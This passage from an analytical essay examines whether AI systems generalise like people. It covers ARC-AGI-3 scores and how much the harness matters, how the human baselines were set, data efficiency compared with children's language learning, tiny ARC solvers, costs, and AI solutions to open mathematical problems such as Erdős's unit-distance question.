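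Chollet's explanation fits the history well. According to the foundation, the newest language models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026 when they had to answer without any adaptation. But adaptation works unusually well on these puzzles because the examples provide an exact check of whether a program reproduces every output grid. A designer extending a typeface has no such check, since a letter can be wrong in ways that no sample reveals.

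### Signs of practice

A score on hidden puzzles is less impressive if the system has practised on millions of similar ones. Chollet and colleagues believe this has happened with the first two versions of ARC-AGI, whether or not developers intended it. Their evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the puzzles as grids of numbers, with instructions that mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Yet its reasoning mentioned "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours that ARC assigns to those numbers.

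This shows that the model knew the format, but not that it had seen the hidden puzzles. It could have learned the colour code from the public puzzles or from web pages that discuss them. Chollet and colleagues accept that they can't measure how much such knowledge helps.

Developers can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, then repeat the process until it has covered most of the kinds of rule that a puzzle is likely to use. Solving a hidden puzzle would then take only local generalisation on Chollet's scale, because the puzzle would be a new example of a familiar kind. The 2025 contest winner relied heavily on artificial puzzles. High scores on the first two versions of ARC-AGI can't rule out that a model generalised only locally.

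### Games with no instructions

The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, partly in response to this problem. It replaces the puzzles with simple video games, and nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player has to explore, build a model of how the game works, infer what counts as winning, and plan a way to get there.

A game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes between moves, so reaction speed doesn't matter. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. In another, the player clicks on controls that lengthen, shorten or rotate coloured parts. Each game has several levels. The first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

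The designers avoided letters, numbers, familiar pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also tested whether two games were too similar. If one program could play both and was less than half as long as two separate programs combined, the games probably had too much in common. To make sure luck wasn't enough, they ran up to a million random moves and checked that these never completed a level beyond the tutorial.

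ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models and 55 fully private ones for contests. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and deliberately use different mechanics. This change from earlier versions should make practice on the public games less helpful.

### Counting moves

The score depends on how many actions a system needs, including those it spends finding out how the game works. For each level, the foundation calculates

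S = min(1.15, h / a)²

where h is the human baseline for the level and a is the number of actions the AI took. A system that needs twice as many actions as people gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. In practice, the foundation stops a system once it has used five times the baseline. (Its paper describes 115% as the maximum for a level, but the formula squares the cap and so allows about 132%.)

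Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the levels have weights of 1 to 5, so a system that completed only the first three at the human rate would get 6/15, or 40%. No game can score more than 100%, and the final score is the average over all games.

A score therefore depends on how many actions a system uses, not only on how many games it wins. A system that finished every level but always used 26% more actions than the baseline would score about 63%.

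Counting actions is a practical way to measure part of what Chollet calls experience. The count leaves out any reasoning the model does between moves, however long, and whatever it learned before it saw the game.

When the foundation released the games, the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 0.10%. Some much simpler systems had scored higher on an earlier preview with only three hidden games. The winner of that contest scored 12.58%. It was a small network that learned to predict which actions would change the picture, and otherwise relied on trying many actions.

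### From below 1% to 99.9%

Scores rose quickly over the summer. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for OpenAI's next flagship under two harnesses. A harness is the software that feeds a model inputs, stores its notes and carries out its actions. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and keeps only the notes a model writes down. The provider adapter uses the company's own tools to preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and summarise long histories.

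| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the adapter run at maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation was surprised to find that once a model understood a game, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people, even when they eventually won.

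The model's notes suggest that it had worked out rules rather than just repeating moves that had worked. In the game with adjustable parts, it kept a compact record of each part's length, each control's position and the order of its planned changes. With a different harness that let it run code, it wrote a maze solver for the game with guards, added rules for combat and patrols, and compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. By contrast, the video models that Kang and colleagues trained tended to imitate the most similar case they had seen in training.

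Faisal reports results that the foundation published for newer models on 4 December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with the adapter. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the standard harness, 81.2%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% with the standard harness and 97.5% with the adapter. The models' ranking therefore depends on the harness, as it would have for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July.

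### What the harness contributes

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the benchmark. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a list of moves and short notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

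Neither change gave the model any information about the games, so both are very different from a harness that contains strategies. Before the release, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried them on the others. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The human designers had supplied a strategy that happened to suit the first game.

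Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, report an even larger gain from a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program and test them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with this harness. That score overstates what the model would achieve in a single attempt, because the researchers reran low-scoring games at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result.

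Chollet makes a similar distinction in a response quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rules out harnesses designed for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings available to every customer. GPT-6 Astra's adapter is acceptable by this standard.

The adapter also seems the fairer basis for comparing a model with people, because the human players could remember their earlier moves. The foundation replies that a future general intelligence should be able to win using only its own notes. That is reasonable, but the foundation did not require it of people. The standard harness remains more useful for comparing one company's model with another's. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% although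 the two figures came from different harnesses. With the standard harness, the rise was from 7.8% to 62.7%.

In the table, the adapter raised the score by 61.5 points with the reasoning effort set to "none", which is puzzling because the adapter preserves reasoning. Better summaries of the history may account for the gain, but the foundation doesn't explain it.

### Which humans set the baseline

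The foundation tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games, with ten people trying each game. It accepted a game only if at least two of the ten completed every level. The baseline for each level was the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it, or the higher of the two middle counts if an even number of people did.

This baseline excludes people who gave up or ran out of time, so as the levels get harder it comes from an increasingly select group, perhaps just two people at the end of some games. An ordinary person who attempts everything will therefore score well below 100%. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. A score near 100% means playing about as well as the people who succeeded.

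In another way, the comparison favours the machine. Participants had about twenty minutes per game and received a fixed fee plus a bonus for each game they completed, with nothing extra for using fewer actions. Pressing a key to see what happens is often quicker for a person than thinking about it, whereas a model can think at length before each move without lowering its score. Some of the 51.7% saving may therefore come from thinking more before acting rather than from learning faster.

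Even so, the model learned the games from less interaction than people needed. It is uncertain how much the model relied on what it had already learned in training. The foundation tries to exclude systems specially prepared for its games, but it can't inspect a company's training data. By the time the foundation wrote *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, people and AI systems had played more than a million games on its platform. Before the full release in March, the foundation had published only three preview games. By the time of GPT-6 Astra, 25 games were public, and only the hidden ones could still be new to the models.

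### Using a rule in more than one way

Someone who has understood the puzzle with the coloured rows can do more than complete the test grid. Beger and colleagues built PotARCin to check whether language models can too. For each puzzle, a model has to do five further things:

- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge whether each of five new pairs of grids follows it
- make up a new pair that follows it
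- repair a pair that breaks it
- work backwards from an output grid to a possible input

With the coloured rows, the last task would be to look at a red row and place the grey cell on the left. Lake and colleagues asked for a similar range of abilities with handwritten characters.

Beger and colleagues tested five models from early 2026 on the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. On the usual task of producing the output grid, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 84% and 89%. Two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, scored 63.4% and 72.9%. Each model passed all five further tasks on between 21% and 58% of these puzzles, and on between 1% and 8% of 50 new puzzles that the researchers made.

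The usual score also predicted the broader one poorly. Claude and Gemini had similar scores on output grids, but Gemini passed all five tasks about 21 percentage points more often. Kimi had the lowest usual score, yet it passed all five almost twice as often as MiniMax and about as often as Claude.

Part of the drop is arithmetic, since a model with an 85% chance of passing each task independently would pass all five only 44% of the time. The models did better than this calculation predicts from their scores on the separate tasks, because they tended to pass or fail all of a puzzle's tasks together. Some failures also reflect general unreliability. Beger and colleagues retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had already passed every task. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials with five different tasks, and in 20.2% of trials with five attempts at the same task. Most of the failures would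 therefore have occurred without changing the task.

Beger and colleagues also compared the models' programs with their other answers. When the program was correct and another answer was wrong, the two agreed only 21% of the time on the old puzzles and 17% on the new ones. They take this as evidence that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. Such contradictions do occur, but the low percentages are weak evidence of how common they are, because a correct program and a wrong answer can hardly ever agree.

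The results on the new puzzles are the most worrying, since the models had probably trained on the old ones. The models were especially bad at spotting mistakes made by people, accepting 47% to 71% of them as correct. But no one has tested people on the five tasks, and many people can't write a program. The researchers only checked that at least one colleague could produce the right output for each new puzzle. They also ran most of the models at low reasoning effort, and all five models are older than GPT-6 Astra. PotARCin shows that a model can produce a correct grid without fully grasping the rule, but it doesn't show whether the best models of December 2026 still have this weakness, or whether people would do much better.

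### Has AI passed the test?

The foundation calls GPT-6 Astra's result a major milestone and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but not general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human. The games are much tidier than real life, with fixed rules, definite goals and moves that always have the same effect in the same situation. On Chollet's scale, learning one new game after another looks like broad generalisation, because the games are unfamiliar but all belong to one family. Extreme generalisation would require success at entirely different kinds of task.

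There is a good case that the result still meets the test as the foundation first stated it. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, an AI system beats the benchmark when it matches or exceeds human efficiency on games it sees for the first time, averaged across all private games. GPT-6 Astra did so on the 55 semi-private games. Chollet had also said that high scores could hide how efficient a system is, and this test measures efficiency directly. The foundation had chosen games with no instructions because it thought current models couldn't handle them.

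Strictly speaking, two conditions remain unmet. The 99.9% doesn't cover the 55 games that the foundation keeps for contests, where the best entry scored 72.56% on limited hardware. The paper also said official scores would be measured without any special harness, and the best result without one is still 81.2%. Neither seems a strong reason to doubt the achievement, because the contest entries are much smaller systems and the adapter only lets the model keep its earlier reasoning.

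Passing an ARC test is not the same as having general intelligence, and the foundation did not decide this after the fact. Chollet wrote as much in December 2024. He proposed that general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

No single result can satisfy that criterion, since somebody might always think of another task. But it does imply that such tasks will become harder to find, and so far they have. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years before a system passed 85%. ARC-AGI-2 lasted at most 16 months, and ARC-AGI-3 less than nine, if we accept the adapter. Developers now put more effort into these tests, which may explain some of the acceleration. The foundation's next version, ARC-AGI-4, will focus on inventing new ideas, which most people don't find easy.

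## How much data do these systems need compared with people?

GPT-6 Astra learned the games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than people did, but that count excludes its earlier training on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. People learn to speak from a tiny fraction as many words, so they seem to be much better learners when all prior experience is included. How much this comparison matters for measuring intelligence depends on whether a model's training counts as knowledge it starts with or as experience it needed, and Chollet's formula can give very different results for the two.

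### Words heard and words read

Children hear 100,000 to a million words a month, and at most 30 to 40 million by the age of three, according to *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026). *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) puts the total at under 100 million by the age of 13. These are rough estimates. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) gives 50 to 200 million for the same age, and *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites about 350 million for an average person of college age.

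Developers count training text in tokens, and an English word is roughly 1.3 tokens. Companies with the strongest closed models rarely publish their totals, but makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, often do. Meta trained Llama 3 (2024) on about 15 trillion tokens, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 (2025) on about 36 trillion. The table converts these totals to words and adds Pythia-160M, a small research model discussed in *Reading Without a Reader*.

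| Learner | Words | Compared with a 13-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Child of 3 | up to 40 million | 0.4 times |
| Child of 13 | 100 million | 1 |
| College-aged adult | 350 million | 3.5 times |
| Pythia-160M | 230 billion | 2,300 times |
| Llama 3 | 11.5 trillion | 115,000 times |
| Qwen3 | 28 trillion | 280,000 times |

Warstadt and colleagues write that language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as much text as a child. That range fits Pythia but is far too low for Qwen3.

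The ratio exaggerates the difference in one respect, because a large model's training text covers law, medicine, programming and many languages that a given child never learns. Children also see and touch the things people talk about, and they can ask questions. For this reason, *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* warns that comparing a model's tokens with the words a person hears may mislead. But blind children learn to talk too, so sight can't be the whole explanation.

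### A child-sized budget

A better comparison gives a model no more text than a child gets. Since 2023, researchers have run a competition along these lines, the BabyLM Challenge, in which entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version. In the first year, over half of the text the organisers supplied was transcribed or scripted speech, and about 40% was meant for or suitable for children.

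Warstadt and colleagues report that the best entries in the first round beat models trained on trillions of words, including Llama 2, on the competition's tests. The winners used LTG-BERT, a design that combines several recent improvements to the transformer. Many other entrants tried to imitate how children learn by putting simple text before difficult text, but this mostly didn't help. A good part of the data large models use is therefore unnecessary for the skills these tests cover, mainly grammar and basic language understanding.

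In the first round, however, entrants could train on the same 100 million words as many times as they liked. The organisers saw in 2024 that more passes gave better results, so for 2025 they capped training at a billion words in total, or ten passes. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, explain that dozens or hundreds of repetitions would be implausible for a child.

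Under the new cap, some models did about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion weights at identifying which of two similar sentences is grammatical. All of them did worse than people on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. On a test of basic knowledge about the world, they scored within a few points of the 50% expected from guessing. In a separate study described by Charpentier and colleagues, models trained on 100 million words did much worse than children at detecting when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation.

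The most important finding for general intelligence is that 100 million words was too little for in-context learning to work reliably. The organisers had hoped to test models by prompting them, but kept the older method of training a model further on as many as 10,000 solved examples of a task. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier research in which the internal mechanism behind in-context learning developed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, about 20 to 40 times what a 13-year-old has heard. A child of that age can pick up a new card game from a short explanation, so these models come much closer to children in grammar than in the ability to learn something new.

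Recent progress has also been slow. GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, had a higher average score than any new entry in the 100-million-word track in 2025, and *BabyLM Turns 4* (2026) keeps it as the text-only baseline for this year's competition.

*Baby Scale* (2026) used even more realistic data: transcripts of what individual children aged 6 to 36 months heard. Models trained on these transcripts improved acceptably on grammar as the amount of text grew, but improved less on meaning and world knowledge than models trained on artificial text. We would expect this if much of what children learn about meaning comes from what is happening around them rather than from the words they hear.

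### Children speed up

Frank found that these systems and people differ in more than the quantity of data. The study used parents' repeated reports of which words their children said, for 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In Frank's model, the odds that a child says a given word depend on the child's ability and the word's difficulty. Ability grows with the logarithm of age, multiplied by a number κ.

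If each word a child heard counted equally at every age, κ would be 1, and doubling the child's age would double the odds. The fitted values of κ were between 10.6 and 13.3. With a κ of 11, doubling the child's age multiplies the odds by 2^11, or about 2,000. Frank gives the example of a toddler who may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, but a few years later hears "ibex" a handful of times at the zoo and repeats it the next day.

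Frank then trained small GPT-2-style language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, about as much as a three-year-old has heard. For these models, κ was close to 1. They improved steadily with more text but didn't become better at learning from it.

Part of the children's acceleration probably comes from learning to learn, because a child who knows most of the words in a sentence can work out the remaining one. Part may come from a maturing brain, and parents' reports also reflect how well a child can pronounce words. We can't separate these causes using Frank's data. We also can't infer much from the result about much larger models, which can use a made-up word after a single definition, as GPT-3 did in 2020. But Frank notes that models normally acquire that ability only after training on far more language than a child hears, which is consistent with the BabyLM organisers'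 findings.

### Prior or experience

So far we have counted words, but Chollet's formula measures information about the solution to a task. A model's training goes into the denominator whether it counts as priors, P, or as experience, E, but the amount it adds can be very different. P can't exceed 1, because nobody can know more than the whole solution, but E can, because a slow learner may need the same information many times.

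Suppose the solution to a task is 1,000 bits long and a model picks up 800 of those bits in training. Counted as a prior, those bits contribute 0.8. Counted as experience, they also contribute 0.8 if the model absorbs them all at the first reading. Now suppose each of 1,000 batches of text contains all 800 bits, but the model absorbs only 0.8 bits from each batch. Each batch counts for what an ideal learner could still have gained from it, which falls steadily from 800 bits towards zero. The total is about 400,000 bits, which divided by the solution's 1,000 bits makes E about 400. The finished model is the same in all three cases, but the denominator is 500 times as large in the last one.

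The argument for treating training as a prior is that the finished network is what people use and test. We treat people the same way when we say that someone learned chess quickly, without counting their years at school.

The argument for treating pretraining as experience is that developers decide what goes into it. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, a post by a developer who builds small puzzle solvers, objects that ARC leaderboards include the cost of running a model but not the cost of pretraining it. Ignoring pretraining hides how much of a model's skill comes from its training data, which Chollet wanted his measure to expose. This argument seems stronger for judging how well a training method works, but a model's training is better treated as a prior when predicting what the finished model will do with a new task.

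### Evolution as pretraining

Defenders of language models often reply that evolution serves as pretraining for people. Hundreds of millions of years of selection shaped the newborn's brain, so they consider it unfair to compare a child with an untrained network. They argue that we should compare the child with a pretrained model, which can also learn from a few examples.

The usual objection is that a genome is too small to do what pretraining does. Human DNA has about three billion letters. Each is one of four, so it takes two bits to store, and the whole genome comes to about 750 megabytes. Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens come to roughly 60 terabytes at four bytes each, which is 80,000 times as much. Even compressed to a tenth of its size, the text would be 8,000 times as large as the genome. A genome can't supply more information about a task than it contains, so evolution can't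 have given anyone a vocabulary or knowledge of tax law.

This reply is good for tasks that depend on knowing a lot, but much weaker for ARC puzzles, which need only core knowledge. The rule of such a puzzle might take a few hundred bits to write down, and 750 megabytes could easily hold everything useful.

The comparison also sets the genome, which is the result of evolution, against the text a model was trained on, which is the input to training. It would be fairer to compare the genome with the model's weights. GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, or some 470 times the size of the genome. If we count all the text used to train a model, we should also count all the lives and deaths that shaped the genome, which nobody knows how to measure in words.

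Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, gave another answer to the evolution argument in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said that models generalise far worse than people and called this a fundamental problem. He accepted that evolution may explain why people learn to see and move so well. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them, so he inferred that people simply have a better way of learning. This argument doesn't depend on the size of the genome, but it assumes that mathematics and programming make little use of older abilities such as language and a sense of number. If they rely heavily on those abilities, evolution could still explain much of why people learn them so well.

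The choice of what to count can reverse the result:

| What we count | Large model | Person | More efficient learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves within a new game | About half the human baseline (GPT-6 Astra) | The baseline | Model |
| All words since birth or the start of training | Trillions | Up to a few hundred million | Person, by tens of thousands of times |
| Relevant knowledge at the start | Unknown, at most 1 | Unknown, at most 1 | Unknown |
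| Everything, including evolution | Trillions of words | Words plus the history of the species | No common unit |

### Solvers that start from almost nothing

Several systems with no pretraining do reasonably well on ARC puzzles, which suggests that solving them doesn't require a huge store of knowledge. The most extreme of these systems, CompressARC, has 76,000 weights and uses no data beyond the puzzle it is solving (ARC Prize, 2025).

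CompressARC starts with a network whose weights are random and trains it to produce the whole puzzle, including the example grids, from a short internal code. Training adjusts the code and the weights to minimise the combined length of the code and any corrections needed to reproduce the known grids exactly. Storing every cell separately would take many bits, so using a regularity such as "the output is the input reflected" makes the description shorter. The network also produces the missing output grid, which training doesn't score, and its version of that grid when training ends is the answer. The process takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on an ordinary graphics card and solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles.

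The Tiny Recursive Model has about seven million weights and relies on repeated correction. It stores the question, its current answer, and a scratchpad of numbers. It updates the scratchpad several times using all three, then uses the scratchpad to revise the answer. It can repeat this cycle up to 16 times, so it can correct early mistakes. The same small network does every step, which lets the model carry out a long computation with few weights.

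| Solver | Weights | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20% | 4% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 45% | 8% |
| The 67-cent transformer | not given | 44% | 7% |
| AlexNot | none | not given | 13.33% |
| Unnamed model in the 2026 contest | 76 million | not given | 35.69% |

For comparison, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which the average person solved 77% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 60% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2.

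A small network can still need a lot of training. According to *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025), the recursive model trains for about 750,000 steps with 768 examples in each, for a total of 576 million presentations, mostly of altered copies of a small collection of public puzzles. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* also objects that the model's stated size of seven million weights leaves out more than 100 million others that store information about individual puzzles. A later version, described in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026), raised the scores to 50.0% and 8.3%.

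The 67-cent transformer gets almost the same results without any recursion. Its developer trained it from scratch on about a thousand puzzles in an hour and a half on one rented graphics card. It learns from the worked examples of all the test puzzles together, but never from their answers. When the developer trained it on each puzzle separately, as CompressARC does, the score fell from 44% to 20%, so more than half of its success depends on training on other puzzles. The newer version predicts only the output grids and scored slightly better than the earlier one, although an earlier post, *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, had credited much of the method's efficiency to predicting the input grids too.

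AlexNot contains no neural network. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes how it searches for programs that describe a puzzle compactly. It keeps and varies the best candidates, and hand-written detectors for patterns such as movement and counting guide the search. Each puzzle takes about 30 seconds on an ordinary processor and costs $0.000035. The winner of the 2025 contest cost about 5,700 times as much per puzzle. Case and Danger combined AlexNot with that winner and scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. The winner alone had scored 24% a year earlier, on the final hidden puzzles.

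These systems show that a modest amount of skill at ARC puzzles takes very little data. But their developers built a lot of knowledge into them. CompressARC's design, for example, assumes that a puzzle works the same way if its colours are swapped or its grids rotated, and AlexNot's detectors are hand-coded core knowledge. Chollet's developer-aware measure would count all of this as priors. These priors are still small compared with the internet, and people probably share them.

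High scores have so far needed much more data. Vahdati and colleagues report that even the 2025 winners needed hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles. Frieder's high-scoring 2026 entry uses a pretrained language model with 176 billion weights. The 76-million-weight model is the best sign that this could change. It has less than a two-thousandth as many weights as Frieder's and still beat the 2025 winning score, though on a different set of puzzles. Faisal reports that its developers trained it from scratch, but not what they trained it on, so it may still have needed a large amount of data, such as millions of artificial puzzles.

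### The price of a game

Learning also takes money and energy. ARC Prize paid ARC-AGI-3 testers $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. Testers attempted about nine games per session, so each attempt cost about $12.78, or $17.78 if the tester completed the game.

GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817. If that covers each of the 55 semi-private games once, the model cost about $342 per game, or 19 times as much as a person who completed the game. Vahdati and colleagues had estimated in early 2026 that even the most efficient leading models cost 20 to 40 times as much per puzzle as human effort, so the ratio for these much harder games is near the low end of that range. With the provider adapter, more reasoning lowered the total cost, from $23,457 with no reasoning to $17,332 at maximum effort.

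ARC Prize argues that most of a participant's fee pays for their time, and that the cost of the energy their brain uses would be closer to the cost of running a computer. A brain uses about 20 watts, which is 0.03 kilowatt-hours over 90 minutes. At $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, that costs about 0.6 cents, or 0.067 cents per game. By this measure, the model costs about half a million times as much as the person.

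That figure is too high as an estimate of energy because it compares the price of a commercial service with the price of raw electricity. ARC Prize gives no energy figure for the model. If OpenAI had spent all $342 on electricity at the same rate, the model would have used about 1,700 kilowatt-hours per game. The real amount must be far lower, since the price also covers chips and buildings. A human player's brain uses only slightly more energy while playing than while daydreaming.

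Vahdati and colleagues calculate that the cost of a high score on ARC-AGI-1 fell from about $4,500 per puzzle to $12 in one year, mostly because newer systems made fewer attempts in parallel. People's advantage in cost is therefore much less secure than their advantage in data.

### The evidence since Sutskever's claim

Frank's study is the strongest evidence for Sutskever's view since the interview. Frank compared models and children that had received similar amounts of similar language, which removes the objection that large models have more to learn. Only the children became better learners as they went along. The BabyLM results from the same month as the interview also support Sutskever, since in-context learning hadn't emerged in models trained on as many words as a 13-year-old has heard. Both studies used small models, and a better model design might do better with the same text.

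The strongest evidence against him is GPT-6 Astra's performance on hidden games. In December 2025, ARC Prize wrote that AI reasoning, unlike human reasoning, was tied to a model's knowledge of a subject. Astra has since beaten the human baseline on the games, which contain no words or familiar pictures. It may have drawn on a great deal of knowledge about games in general, but the people had probably played video games before too.

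This is strong evidence against the claim that trained models generalise much worse than people to new tasks, at least where the tasks are small and have fixed rules. It does not address the claim about learning from scratch. No result here comes close to demonstrating a machine that is trained on what a child hears and becomes able to learn what a child can learn.

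## Do AI solutions to open mathematical problems show the generalisation said to be missing?

The hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 are new to a model, but people have already solved them. Open mathematical problems are ones nobody has solved, in some cases after more than a century of trying. In 2026, AI systems solved many of these problems, including some of the most famous. These solutions are the best evidence so far that AI systems can produce results that were not in their training data. However, people posed the problems, and the solutions, as far as mathematicians understand them, mostly combine known methods in ways nobody had tried.

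### No answer to leak

Test scores are hard to interpret when the training data may contain close variants of the test items, as Spiesberger and colleagues found for programming problems. An open problem avoids this difficulty because nobody has written down a solution. It is also new in both of Chollet's senses, since neither the system nor its developers have seen the answer before.

Some problems listed as open have already been solved. In October 2025, OpenAI employees announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had only found solutions that other people had already published. This is very unlikely to happen with the most famous problems, because many specialists would know of a solution.

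The training data may still contain the methods that a solution needs. Under Chollet's formula, that knowledge would count as priors. But generations of mathematicians had much of the same knowledge and did not find the solution, so what they missed can't have been trivial. It could have been a new use of an old method or an entirely new idea, and the two would be evidence of different abilities.

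### Combining, exploring and transforming

The British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden described three kinds of creativity in *The Creative Mind* (1990). Combining brings familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as a good metaphor does. Exploring means working within accepted rules, such as those of a musical style, to find out what they allow. Transforming means changing the rules to allow ideas that were impossible before. Mathematicians did this in the 19th century when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and obtained new geometries. Completing an alphabet in a given typeface style is exploring, while breaking Helvetica into pieces for the first time was closer to transforming.

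*OMEGA* (2025) used Boden's scheme to test how language models generalise in mathematics. Its problems come from templates, so the researchers could control how the test problems differed from the training problems.

| Kind of generalisation | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Count the rectangles in an octagon | Count them in a 12-sided figure |
| Compositional | Find the greatest common divisor of polynomials, and separately find roots | Find the divisor, then its roots |
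| Transformative | Problems that a familiar method solves, such as listing cases | Problems that need a different approach, such as working backwards |

The researchers gave models from Alibaba's Qwen series extra training on such problems. This improved results a good deal on the exploratory tests, less on the compositional ones and hardly at all on the transformative ones. Leading models without the extra training did much worse as the problems became more complex.

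These results are weak evidence about current systems because the paper came out in June 2025, so all its models are at least a year and a half old. Its categories are also narrower than Boden's. Counting rectangles in a larger figure resembles the tests in which networks had to carry out longer commands than those in training. In the transformative tests, the researchers had to know the unusual method to write the problem, so it is new only to the model, whereas an open problem can require a method that nobody knows.

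### Points one unit apart

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 pairs, but a square grid with well-chosen spacing gives many more. If neighbouring points are a fifth of a unit apart, a point well inside the grid is one unit from 12 others. Four are five steps away along its row or column, and eight are three steps away in one direction and four in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5².

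Larger grids allow spacings that give each point more partners, but the number of partners grows very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, meaning that for any fixed δ > 0, the number of such pairs among n points stays below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough. An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026, so for some fixed δ > 0, there are arrangements of arbitrarily many points with more than n^(1+δ) such pairs.

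The square grid works because its points behave like the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with much larger number systems and used existing theorems from algebraic number theory to show that suitable ones exist. In Boden's terms this is mainly combining existing ideas, though nobody had used these theorems to beat the grid before.

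People supplied the question and the theory but not the connection between them. They had mostly expected the conjecture to be true, so a model that only repeated the opinions in its training data would have tried to prove it. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* treats the result as proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics without help. It also notes that mathematical results differ in significance, so Epoch AI sorts its collection of open problems into tiers.

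### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Riemann proposed in 1859, is about how prime numbers are distributed. One version states that the number of primes up to x differs from a standard estimate by little more than the square root of x. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it in November 2026 with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* reports that a check of all 175,187 files found no errors.

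Mathematicians already had a proof of a simpler version, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. One method, due to Sergei Stepanov, constructs a polynomial that is zero at every point to be counted. A polynomial cannot have more zeros than its degree, so the degree limits the number of points. The limit is tighter if each zero counts several times, which happens when the polynomial's derivatives are also zero there. But nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number, so it was unclear how to use repeated zeros for ordinary primes.

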